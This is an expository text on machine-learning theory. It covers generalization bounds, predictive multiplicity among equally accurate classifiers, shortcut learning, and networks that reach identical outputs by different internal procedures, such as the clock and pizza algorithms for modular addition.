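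We can also divide the risk unequally. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a bound that gives each classifier h its own share P(h). We must choose the shares before seeing the training data, and the shares must add up to at most 1. The bound for h then contains ln(1/P(h)) instead of ln|H|. If the share halves with every extra bit of description, a classifier with a short description gets a good bound even when H also contains classifiers with enormous descriptions. To apply the bound, we train a network by any method, measure its training error, compress the network into a file, and put the file's length into the formula.

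Counting the classifiers in H doesn't work when the weights can be any real numbers, because H is then infinite. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the largest number of cases that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Take the three messages that each contain just one of the words "prize", "click" and "meeting". A perceptron with these three words can label the messages in all eight ways, by making each weight positive or negative. It cannot do this for any set of four messages, so its VC dimension is 3. For a perceptron with fifty thousand words, the VC dimension is fifty thousand. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the central theorem for classifiers with two labels, which is that with enough training cases, the training error is close to the true error for all classifiers in H at once, whatever the source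 of the data, if and only if the VC dimension is finite. Fewer cases are needed when the dimension is smaller.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a classifier that picks its weights at random for each new case. Before seeing the data, someone chooses a distribution P over possible weights. After training, they choose a second distribution Q, typically a cloud around the trained weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

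average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

where the averages are over random picks from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same picks, and measures how far Q has moved from P. If many settings near the trained weights work about as well, Q can be a broad cloud. Its divergence from P is then smaller, much as it takes fewer words to name a city than a house. The bound is therefore tighter the less precisely one has to specify which network is meant.

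### What the bounds assume and promise

All these bounds assume that the cases used to calculate them and the cases classified later come independently from the same source. If spammers change their wording, the limit of 6.2% no longer holds.

The bounds also limit only the average error. Suppose 5% of all mail is about office prize draws. A filter that misclassifies all of those messages and no others has a true error of 5%, which is within the limit even though the filter blocks every legitimate invitation to a draw. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, divided the space of possible images into regions and found that the errors of large image classifiers were concentrated in some of them. Conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels for each case, also usually guarantees only an average, whereas robustness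 certificates apply to a particular input.

### The substitution argument

A theorem may bound the error of every classifier that has certain properties, such as a given training error and description length. Two classifiers can share these properties but decide differently. The theorem gives both the same bound, so we can't tell from the bound which one is in use. We can learn no more about how a classifier decides from the guarantee than from those properties.

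The held-out bound depends on the number of wrong verdicts. Two filters that each make 500 mistakes on the same 10,000 emails get the same bound, even if one relies on links, the other relies on spelling, and they have no mistakes in common.

A guarantee can still narrow down what the learned function could be. An error limit of 6.2% rules out every function with a higher error, and a limit of zero would determine practically all the verdicts, though not how the classifier reaches them. The three-word filter gives the same eight verdicts whether it adds up weights or first checks for the word "meeting", so any guarantee that depends only on verdicts applies equally to both procedures.

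A theorem could make assumptions about the learned procedure itself. It might apply, for example, only to filters that count suspicious words and subtract the number of reassuring ones. To apply it to a trained filter, someone would first have to study the filter and find out that it works that way.

This makes the argument hard to deny but rather modest. How much we can learn about a classifier from a guarantee depends on which properties the guarantee covers, and some theorems cover properties that reveal more than the number of mistakes does.

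### Margins and file sizes

One such property is the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training case. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) recounts how Peter Bartlett proved bounds in the 1990s that depend on the margin and the size of the weights instead of the number of weights. These bounds help with large networks, and they do tell us something about how the classifier behaves.

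The two perceptrons that trained on (3, 1) and (−1, −3) in opposite orders ended with different weights, (3, 1) for one and (1, 3) for the other. Both have a training error of zero, and both lists of weights have length √10. Dividing the scores of the training cases by this length gives their distances from the boundary, 3.2 and 1.9 for the first perceptron and 1.9 and 3.2 for the second, so both have a margin of 1.9. Any bound based on margin, weight size and training error therefore has the same value for both, even though they put the new case (1, −2) in opposite classes.

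The margin guarantees that any input closer than 1.9 to a training case is classified the same way as that case. The new case lies 3.6 from one training case and 2.2 from the other, so the margin does not determine how it is classified. The margin also does not show which of the two features counts for more, which is how the two perceptrons differ.

A classifier's description length can show that it did not simply memorize its training labels. Storing random yes-or-no labels for 10,000 training cases takes about 10,000 bits. If a classifier fits a training set of that size well and can be described in 1,000 bits, it can't have learned the labels one by one and must exploit some regularity in the data. That would reassure someone who worried that a medical classifier had memorized its patients. But the bound uses only the length of the description, and a filter that relies on "prize" can have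 a description exactly as long as one that relies on "click". To find out which regularity the classifier exploits, someone has to examine the description itself, and as Lillicrap and Kording noted of compressed image classifiers, it may be no easier to understand than the original weights.

Networks that classify identically can also have different weight-based bounds. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, consider a network with one hidden unit, which multiplies its input by a weight w₁, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies the result by w₂. Multiplying w₁ by ten and dividing w₂ by ten leaves every output the same. Suppose both weights start at 1, P is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the cloud Q has a spread in each direction equal to the size of that weight. The rescaling then raises the divergence KL(Q‖P) from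 1 to about 99, and larger factors increase it without limit. For networks for two image collections, Rouchouse and colleagues searched for the rescaling that gave the best bound. This typically halved the bound and made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous, without changing any verdicts. So a network with a better weight-based guarantee does not necessarily decide in a better or simpler way.

### Deep networks up to 2020

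Creel remarked in 2020 that guarantees rarely apply to deep networks. An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), had already shown how serious this difficulty was. They trained a network with 1.6 million weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It correctly classified all of these images and 86% of the test images. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings. The network again got every training image right, but only 10% of the test images, which is what guessing would achieve.

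Both networks have the same hypothesis class, number of training images and training error. A bound that depends only on these must be the same for both, and since one network has an error of 90%, the bound can't be below 90% for either. This is the substitution argument applied to error rates. We can't tell from the properties in a VC bound whether a network has learned anything, let alone how it decides. Zhang and colleagues point out that bounds based on uniform stability have the same problem, because uniform stability, which measures how sensitive a learning algorithm is to the replacement of one training case, doesn't depend on the labels.

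Dziugaite and Roy then showed that a non-vacuous bound was possible. They trained networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The best available upper limits on these networks' VC dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million, far too high to be useful. Starting from the trained weights, they adjusted a cloud Q to make the PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible. For one network with 471,000 weights, KL(Q‖P) was 5,144, or about 7,400 bits. The bounds were between 16% and 22%. For a network trained on random labels, the bound was a vacuous 135%.

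These bounds were a breakthrough for theorists but had little practical use, since tests on held-out images showed an error of only about 3%. They also applied to randomized networks, with new weights drawn from Q for every image, rather than to the original networks. In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) reported that many other bounds were vacuous or moved in the wrong direction, for example by rising with more training data while the actual error fell. They also listed seven requirements for a good theory of generalization. Its predictions should reflect the effects of the data's complexity, the amount of data, the network's design and the training method, and they should be close to the true error, quick to compute and rigorous. A theory could meet all seven requirements without explaining anything about how a particular network classifies images.

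So Creel's remark was fair for bounds computed from training data, but it was never true of the held-out bound, which applies to any network that can be tested on fresh cases from the right source.

### Deep networks since 2025

Wilson argues that deep learning never required anyone to rethink generalization. A network that can fit random labels may still get a good bound if it fits the real ones with a solution that compresses well. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, storing random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, which makes the bound based on description length vacuous. A network that has learned from the real labels may need far fewer bits, and then the two networks rightly get different bounds.

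Sterkenburg and colleagues object to a common explanation of deep learning's success, that training favours simple networks and simple networks generalize. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole hypothesis class. They argue that no comparable theorem exists for the simplicity of an individual network, and that using the word "simple" for both hides this gap. Wilson's bound does use the length of an individual network's description, but that length depends on a code chosen before seeing the data, and with a suitable code any given network has a one-bit description. The bound holds because the code was fixed in advance, whether or not the networks with short descriptions are simple in any other sense. A short description is therefore weaker evidence that a network learned a simple procedure than it seems.

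Non-vacuous bounds now exist for many more networks. Than and Phan derive theirs from how the training images are spread over 200 regions. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) bounds the error of a second network, the surrogate, and adds a limit on how often the original disagrees with it. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the activity in a network's last hidden layer. All three methods apply to ordinary networks without altering them. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the errors of language models that judge whether another model's response is safe. Its bounds use the length of the file that stores the judges' final adjustments.

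| Source | Classifier and data | Bound on the error | What the proof uses about the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Than and Phan | ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet photographs | 40.5% (test error 15.6%) | training error |
| Bazinet and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 17.4% (test error 5.8%) | agreement with a surrogate |
| Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 12.4% (test error 4.3%) | grouping of images in the last hidden layer, agreement with a vote based on it, stability under retraining |
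| Lamb and colleagues | five safety judges, BeaverTails | 16.9% to 22.6% | training error, length of the adjustment file |

These results give us deep networks with guarantees, the test case that Creel's example lacked, so we can ask whether the guarantees have made the networks any easier to understand.

Than and Phan's bounds cover 30 networks with up to 645 million weights, trained on 1.3 million photographs. In the basic version, every network's bound is its training error plus 36.65 percentage points, because the added term depends only on the images and the regions. A better choice of regions lowers the added term to about 26.5 points for the ConvNeXt and ResNet networks. The bounds don't reliably rank the networks by test error. ViT-L/16, a vision transformer, has the lowest basic bound, 40.1%, and a test error of 20.3%, whereas the largest RegNet in the comparison has a bound of 42.2%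 and a test error of 11.8%. Than and Phan also prove a more detailed bound that uses the network's error in each region. Nobody can compute it exactly, but one part of it followed the test error closely across six networks. That part shows where a network goes wrong, but not what the network does there.

Bazinet and colleagues prove their guarantee for a network through a surrogate, a second classifier that stands in for it. If the surrogate is wrong on at most 10% of cases and the original network disagrees with it on at most 5%, the original is wrong on at most 15%. The surrogate can be any classifier, including one that works quite differently from the original. On CIFAR-10, an older type of bound based on the size of the weights came out at about 4 × 10²¹ percent, and Than and Phan's at 91%, slightly worse than guessing. Bazinet and colleagues got their best result, 17.4%, with a surrogate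 trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, which is essentially a held-out test. With 10,000 fresh labelled images, the simple held-out formula would limit the same network's error to about 7%. This is the tightest of these guarantees, and it uses the least information about the inside of the network.

Researchers still have reasons to want bounds that don't need a held-out test. Lamb and colleagues point out that labelled safety data can be too scarce to set some aside for testing, and that a held-out test gives little insight into which properties of a network make it generalize well. They studied five judges from the Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard families with up to eight billion weights. Engineers adapt such a model to new safety rules by freezing its weights and training a small adaptor, a set of extra numbers that modifies them. With LoRA, a standard kind of adaptor,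 the adaptor files for BeaverTails, a set of 300,567 labelled responses, took between 0.8 and 28 million bits, and all the bounds were vacuous. Lamb and colleagues designed a much smaller adaptor that takes as little as 80 bits, the size of ten letters of text. By the simple formula above, 80 bits add about one percentage point to the bound on BeaverTails and about 19 points on a benchmark with only 792 examples. The smaller adaptor's test error on BeaverTails was between 2.1 and 6.7 points higher than LoRA's.

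Eighty bits are far too few to store the labels of 300,567 responses, so we know that the adaptor has not memorized them. But we know hardly anything else about how the judge decides. The file is so short only because it leaves out the frozen language model, whose billions of weights do almost all of the judge's processing of a response. Two judges whose adaptors had the same length and training error would get the same bound, even if one reacted to alarming words and the other to what a response would help someone do. The bound also no longer applies if there is a change in the model that writes the responses, its instructions, or the kinds of prompts it receives.

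Göring and colleagues come closest to a guarantee from which we can learn something about the inside of a network. They treat the activity of the last hidden layer for each image as a point in space. To classify a new image, they find the nearest training images and take a vote among their labels. Their bound adds up three quantities, with an allowance for chance in each: how often this vote is wrong, how often the network's classification differs from it, and how often the network's classifications change after retraining without part of the data. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the bound was 44.6%, against a test error of 19.4%.

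We learn from these numbers that the network brings images of the same class close together before it classifies them, and that it nearly always gives an image the same class as its neighbours. This is a relevant fact about an intermediate stage of the learned procedure. Göring and colleagues also trained networks on photographs of house numbers with a penalty for placing images of the same class close together. These networks still classified almost all the training images correctly, but their accuracy on new images fell sharply towards the level of guessing.

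However, this fact concerns the result a network produces for an image more than how it produces that result. Suppose that in a collection of photographs the cats are nearly always indoors and the dogs outdoors. A network that recognizes sofas and lawns could then group the images as neatly as one that recognizes ears and muzzles. If the votes, the disagreements and the effects of retraining were equally frequent for both networks, they would get the same bound. Göring and colleagues accept the general point and count it in favour of their approach. They write that a network with a hundred million weights and one with a hundred thousand "will receive the same bound" if they arrange the images in the same way.

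## Equally accurate classifiers that decide cases differently

Suppose a bank has two classifiers for loan applications, and each gives the wrong verdict on 5% of applicants. The only verdicts are yes and no, so whenever the classifiers disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. They can disagree about at most 5% + 5% = 10% of applicants, which happens if they are never both wrong about the same applicant. Among 100,000 applicants, up to 10,000 verdicts would depend on which classifier the bank deployed. Even if the two made their mistakes independently, the number would still be 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 100,000 = 9,500.

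With more classifiers, more applicants can get conflicting verdicts. Twenty classifiers could each be wrong about a different 5% of applicants, so that every applicant would get the wrong verdict from one classifier and the right verdict from the other nineteen. We have to measure trained classifiers to find out whether they differ this much in practice.

### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

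In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of thirty variables to predict a quantity, and usually many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three features, using new random starting weights each time. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

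Breiman worried mainly about explanations. If several equations predict equally well but use different variables, a statistician can't tell from their accuracy which variables matter in the world. Such equations may still give the same prediction in every case. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, therefore introduced a separate term, predictive multiplicity, for when equally good classifiers give conflicting predictions.

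The measurement starts with a baseline classifier that has error R and a small tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every classifier in the hypothesis class whose error is at most R + ε. Discrepancy is the largest share of verdicts that could change if one other member replaced the baseline. Ambiguity is the share of cases in which at least one member disagrees with the baseline. By the same arithmetic as for the bank, discrepancy is at most R + (R + ε) = 2R + ε, but ambiguity can reach 100%.

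Marx and colleagues illustrate this with 100 cases that have two yes/no features. There are 25 cases for each combination, and the right verdict is + if exactly one feature is present. No linear classifier can get all four groups right. The best ones get three right, and there are four ways to do that:

| Features present | Right verdict | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | − | − | − | − | + |
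| second only | + | + | + | − | + |
| first only | + | + | − | + | + |
| both | − | + | − | − | − |

Each classifier has a 25% error rate. Any two disagree on 50 of the 100 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. Every group gets a wrong verdict from one of the four classifiers, so ambiguity is 100%.

### How much accurate classifiers disagree

Marx and colleagues then measured both quantities on eight American datasets about people who were arrested again or failed to appear in court. They used linear classifiers because an exact search of the whole Rashomon set is possible for these. One dataset came from a journalistic investigation of the COMPAS risk scores and covered 5,380 people with 18 features each. The best linear classifier was wrong about 32.7% of the people it was trained on, compared with about half for guessing. With a tolerance of one percentage point, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity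 was 44%. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

For one person in the COMPAS data, the baseline predicted a new arrest, while another classifier with the same training and test error predicted none. The baseline gave being 25 or younger a weight of only 0.5, while its largest weights were over 16. The other classifier gave it 10.3. Anyone can read both sets of weights, so predictive multiplicity is a different problem from opacity. But the pair is a real example for the substitution argument, because the two classifiers have the same error rate despite their different weights.

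In neural networks, chance alone can produce such differences. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training setup underspecified if it could return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On average, two copies gave different labels to 16% of the test images. Since each was wrong about 24% of the images, they could have disagreed on up to 48%, so many of their mistakes coincided. Copies of a larger model that was 86.2% accurate disagreed on 6.4%.

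The differences grew when D'Amour and colleagues used images unlike those in the standard test. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51% of the images. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy across copies rose from 0.1 to 2.4 points. The researchers also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies performed similarly on the standard test images but varied more on 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. A hospital with such a camera could not have predicted from the standard test how well its copy would perform.

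*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares several sources of chance in training, including the order of the data, and reports ambiguity of up to about 50% among models with similar accuracy. A larger Rashomon set did not necessarily mean more ambiguity. For most types of model, researchers cannot search the whole set, so they sample it. Marx and colleagues found that sampling can greatly underestimate ambiguity. Their sample of 1,100 linear classifiers that differed only in their training penalties gave an ambiguity of 10% for the COMPAS data, instead of 44%. By contrast, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that small samples came close to the ambiguity of a set of about two million decision trees. It recommends varying everything that matters, including the training data.

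Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. From the records of 17,542 releases, they built scoring systems with whole-number weights that were more accurate than the existing one. Systems with quite different weights agreed about individual prisoners far more often than they would in the worst case.

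This is compatible with the high ambiguity in the COMPAS data, because the two studies measured different things. Ambiguity is the share of people about whom at least one classifier in an enormous set disagrees with the others, whereas Singh and Castillo measured how often the classifiers they had found agreed with each other. The twenty classifiers that are each wrong about a different 5% have an ambiguity of 100%, yet any two of them agree about 90% of applicants. Ambiguity is the relevant figure for a prisoner who wants to know whether some equally good system would have given a lower rating, while average agreement is more useful to a prison service that wants to know how much would change if it retrained its system.

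### Language models as classifiers

A language model can act as a classifier if a user asks it to choose between labels. Each wording or arrangement of the question gives a slightly different classifier with the same weights. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions. On a medical benchmark, they changed only the order of the answer options. The accuracy of Llama2-13B-Chat stayed at about 35%, with a standard deviation of less than half a point, but its answer changed for about 60% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct was about equally accurate and changed its answer for 31%. These small, older models answered most of the questions wrong, which left a lot of room for disagreement.

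Newer models seem more consistent. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers independently classified the same texts with the same instructions. Recent models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) found that language models matched the official labels for rude posts on the social network Bluesky 84% to 91% of the time, while agreement between human moderators ranged from 83% to 92%.

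Nakamura and colleagues also found that the models disagreed mostly about texts that divided the humans, and that clearer instructions increased agreement. They conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, so there may be no single right answer. This is a good reason not to treat every conflicting verdict as an error. But it doesn't help the person whose post a moderator removes, since a different model might have left it up. It also doesn't apply to the COMPAS data, which records whether each person was arrested again.

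*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares the rules that AI moderators cite for their decisions. When Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 agreed about a post, they cited similar rules, with a correlation of 0.87. When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.48. The cited rules may not explain why the models disagreed. A citation is another output of the model, so we can't assume that the rule played any part in producing the verdict.

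### Accurate because of an unwanted cue

Classifiers with the same accuracy may rely on different cues, including unintended ones. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines shortcut learning as the use of correlations that help prediction in the training data but have no causal connection to the task. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists known examples of such cues from medicine, some of which are invisible to people. They include the hospital where staff took an X-ray, the manufacturer of a scanner, and the ink marks that surgeons draw on skin.

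D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. In the first, a classifier can do equally well with or without the shortcut, and chance in training determines whether it uses the shortcut. They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT, differing only in their random seeds, to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them matched human ratings about equally well. They then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. They compared the results with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the versions relied on gender to very different degrees.

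In the second, the shortcut improves accuracy on the training data and on any test data from the same source, so every accurate classifier is likely to use it. The best-known case is from the 1990s, when a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would then admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount what happened. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived.)

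Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that their risk fell below that of other patients. But a hospital that sent them home because of the rule would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk.

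Nobody had found the asthma rule in the neural networks, but the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it too, because they had trained on the same data. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature. They rejected the networks because they couldn't find out what other patterns of this kind the networks contained. If pregnant women also got especially intensive care, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home too. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the same rule, because the researchers could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

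Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their model adds up a separate curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and doctors can inspect each one. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and a random forest, and it too assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care.

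The accuracy figures were correct. In the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the uncorrected model a good one for health insurers, who need to predict how many patients will die under existing care. Performance guarantees assume that later cases, including their outcomes, come from the same distribution as the test cases. If a hospital acts on the predictions and starts sending patients with asthma home, that assumption fails, because the same kinds of patients still arrive but more of them die. A held-out test can't reveal the problem in advance, since its patients also received the old care.

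In medical imaging, the same assumption can fail because the images change. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines a classifier for collapsed lungs whose training data were deliberately chosen so that every positive case has a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A classifier that looked only for drains would find every collapsed lung in a test set collected in the same way, but it would miss every one that doctors had not yet treated, in the patients who still needed a diagnosis. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits real chest X-rays to test how diagnostic models respond, and the results suggest that leading models may use shortcuts too.

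### Voting and abstaining

Instead of choosing one classifier, a bank or a hospital could train many and take a majority vote, which removes much of the influence of chance. Suppose 60% of the classifiers that a training setup could return would approve a certain loan. A single classifier then has a 60% chance of approving it, but a vote among 101 of them has about a 98% chance. If only 51% would approve the loan, the vote has about a 58% chance of approving it, so the closest cases still depend largely on chance.

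Voting can also make verdicts more accurate. Breiman compared single decision trees with random forests, in which many randomly varied trees vote. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% for printed letters and from 17.1% to 6.2% for handwritten digits, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes. In the example with classifiers A to D, each classifier is wrong on 25 of the 100 cases, but the majority is right on all of them.

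*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that if a system abstains whenever any competing model disagrees, its abstention rate equals the ambiguity. For the COMPAS data, this would leave 44% of people without a verdict. Abstaining only when the models' vote is close would leave fewer, but someone would have to choose the cutoff and decide the remaining cases.

Singh and Castillo object that voting makes a system harder to interpret and that people dislike having their fate decided at random. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the accurate models assigns. Nobody would then get a high rating just because of which of these models the prison used. Because the policy can only lower ratings, it can miss more future offenders than any single model in the group.

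None of these methods corrects a mistake that all the classifiers share. The readable rules, logistic regression and the later model with curves all learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, so a vote among them would have repeated the mistake unanimously. Similarly, Ganesh and colleagues tested language models on a benchmark of common misconceptions and found that most of the models' wrong answers stayed the same however the researchers arranged the prompt. Four standard methods for detecting false answers were better at separating stable answers from unstable ones than true answers from false ones.

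Voting usually doesn't help us understand how a classifier made its decision, either. Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because the votes of a hundred trees are difficult to follow. Even in the small example, a vote of three to one for + does not reveal the committee's rule, that exactly one feature must be present. We can see the rule only because the whole table has four lines.

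Linear classifiers are an exception if we average their scores instead of counting votes. The average score equals the score from the averaged weights, so the two perceptrons trained in opposite orders, with weights (3, 1) and (1, 3), combine into one with weights (2, 2), which is as easy to read as either. This doesn't generally work for neural networks, which can end up in separate valleys of the loss. To use a committee of such networks, we have to run every member, and to understand how it reached a decision, we have to work out many learned procedures instead of one.

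## Classifiers with the same outputs and different inner procedures

The three-word spam filter could reach the same eight verdicts either by adding up weights or by first checking for the word "meeting". Two networks made from the same kind of unit are a clearer example, because we can look at what each unit does, whereas someone might object that the filter's two procedures are just two descriptions of one rule.

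### Two networks for "exactly one"

Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No linear classifier could learn this rule in the example with 100 cases, so the network needs hidden units. Each unit is a perceptron that outputs 1 or 0.

In network A, one hidden unit computes "at least one" (x₁ + x₂ > 0.5) and the other computes "not both" (−x₁ − x₂ > −1.5). The network outputs 1 only if both hidden units output 1, so the threshold on their sum is 1.5. In network B, one hidden unit computes "first without second" (x₁ − x₂ > 0.5) and the other computes "second without first" (x₂ − x₁ > 0.5). This network outputs 1 if either hidden unit outputs 1, so the threshold is 0.5.

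| Inputs | A: at least one | A: not both | A: output | B: first without second | B: second without first | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Networks A and B have matching outputs in all four rows, so even testing every possible input can't tell them apart. Their hidden values differ, and not just in their labels. In A, the hidden values are the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the output unit receives no information about which input was on. In B, they show which input was on but are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

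The difference in procedure matters when a network is damaged or its inputs change. If the first hidden unit breaks and always outputs 0, network A never outputs 1 again, while B still does when only the second input is on. The networks can also disagree if their inputs come from sensors that begin to send values between 0 and 1. When both sensors send 0.6, A outputs 1 because the sum, 1.2, lies between its two thresholds, and B outputs 0 because the difference between the inputs is zero. We can predict these results from the two procedures, but not from the four input-output pairs.

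### Addition on a circle

A person designed networks A and B. To find out whether trained networks differ in the same way, researchers need a task that many networks learn perfectly. One such task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock, where p is 12, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Modular addition is a classification task because the network takes a pair of numbers and outputs one of p classes.

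Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, with p = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. Only after about 10,000 passes through the data did its accuracy on the other pairs rise to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights and the internal activity how the trained network adds:

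1. It turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). The angle w is 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines the coordinates of the two numbers to get the point for their sum, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only if c is the right answer.
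4. It does this for several frequencies, adds up the results for each c, and gives the answer with the highest total.

The clock face shows why one frequency is not enough. With k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The right answer scores cos(0°) = 1, but its neighbour 2 scores cos(30°) = 0.87. With k = 5, each hour is 150°, so the right answer still scores 1, but 2 scores −0.87. When we add the scores from both frequencies, the right answer has a total of 2, and no wrong answer has more than 1. For p = 113, a single frequency would give the right answer a lead of only 0.0015. The trained network used five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

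The evidence for this account is unusually good. A formula with these five frequencies explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and when Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with the formula, the loss on new pairs fell. When they removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance dropped to chance, and when they removed all the others instead, it improved slightly.

They also found that the procedure formed gradually, well before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The network got all its training pairs right throughout, first by memorizing them and later by adding angles, so its training error did not show that its procedure was changing.

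### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues call this procedure the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They trained similar networks with p = 59 and found that some seemed to use a different procedure, which they call the pizza.

Both procedures first place the numbers on a circle. The clock then adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. The pizza finds the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, 12 and 1, 10 and 3, and 5 and 8 all add up to 1 o'clock, and their midpoints all lie on one straight line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is on. Midpoints for the same sum can lie on opposite sides of the centre, so the network uses absolute values to treat both sides the same. Hidden units that replace negative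 numbers with zero can compute absolute values easily, but not products.

The pizza has a weakness that the clock does not share. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The sums are different, but a network that has only the midpoint can't tell them apart. In general, the two procedures give a possible answer c these scores:

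clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The additional factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite get weak scores. The trained networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. A pizza network got 33% of the pairs right with only one circle left in place and 91% with three.

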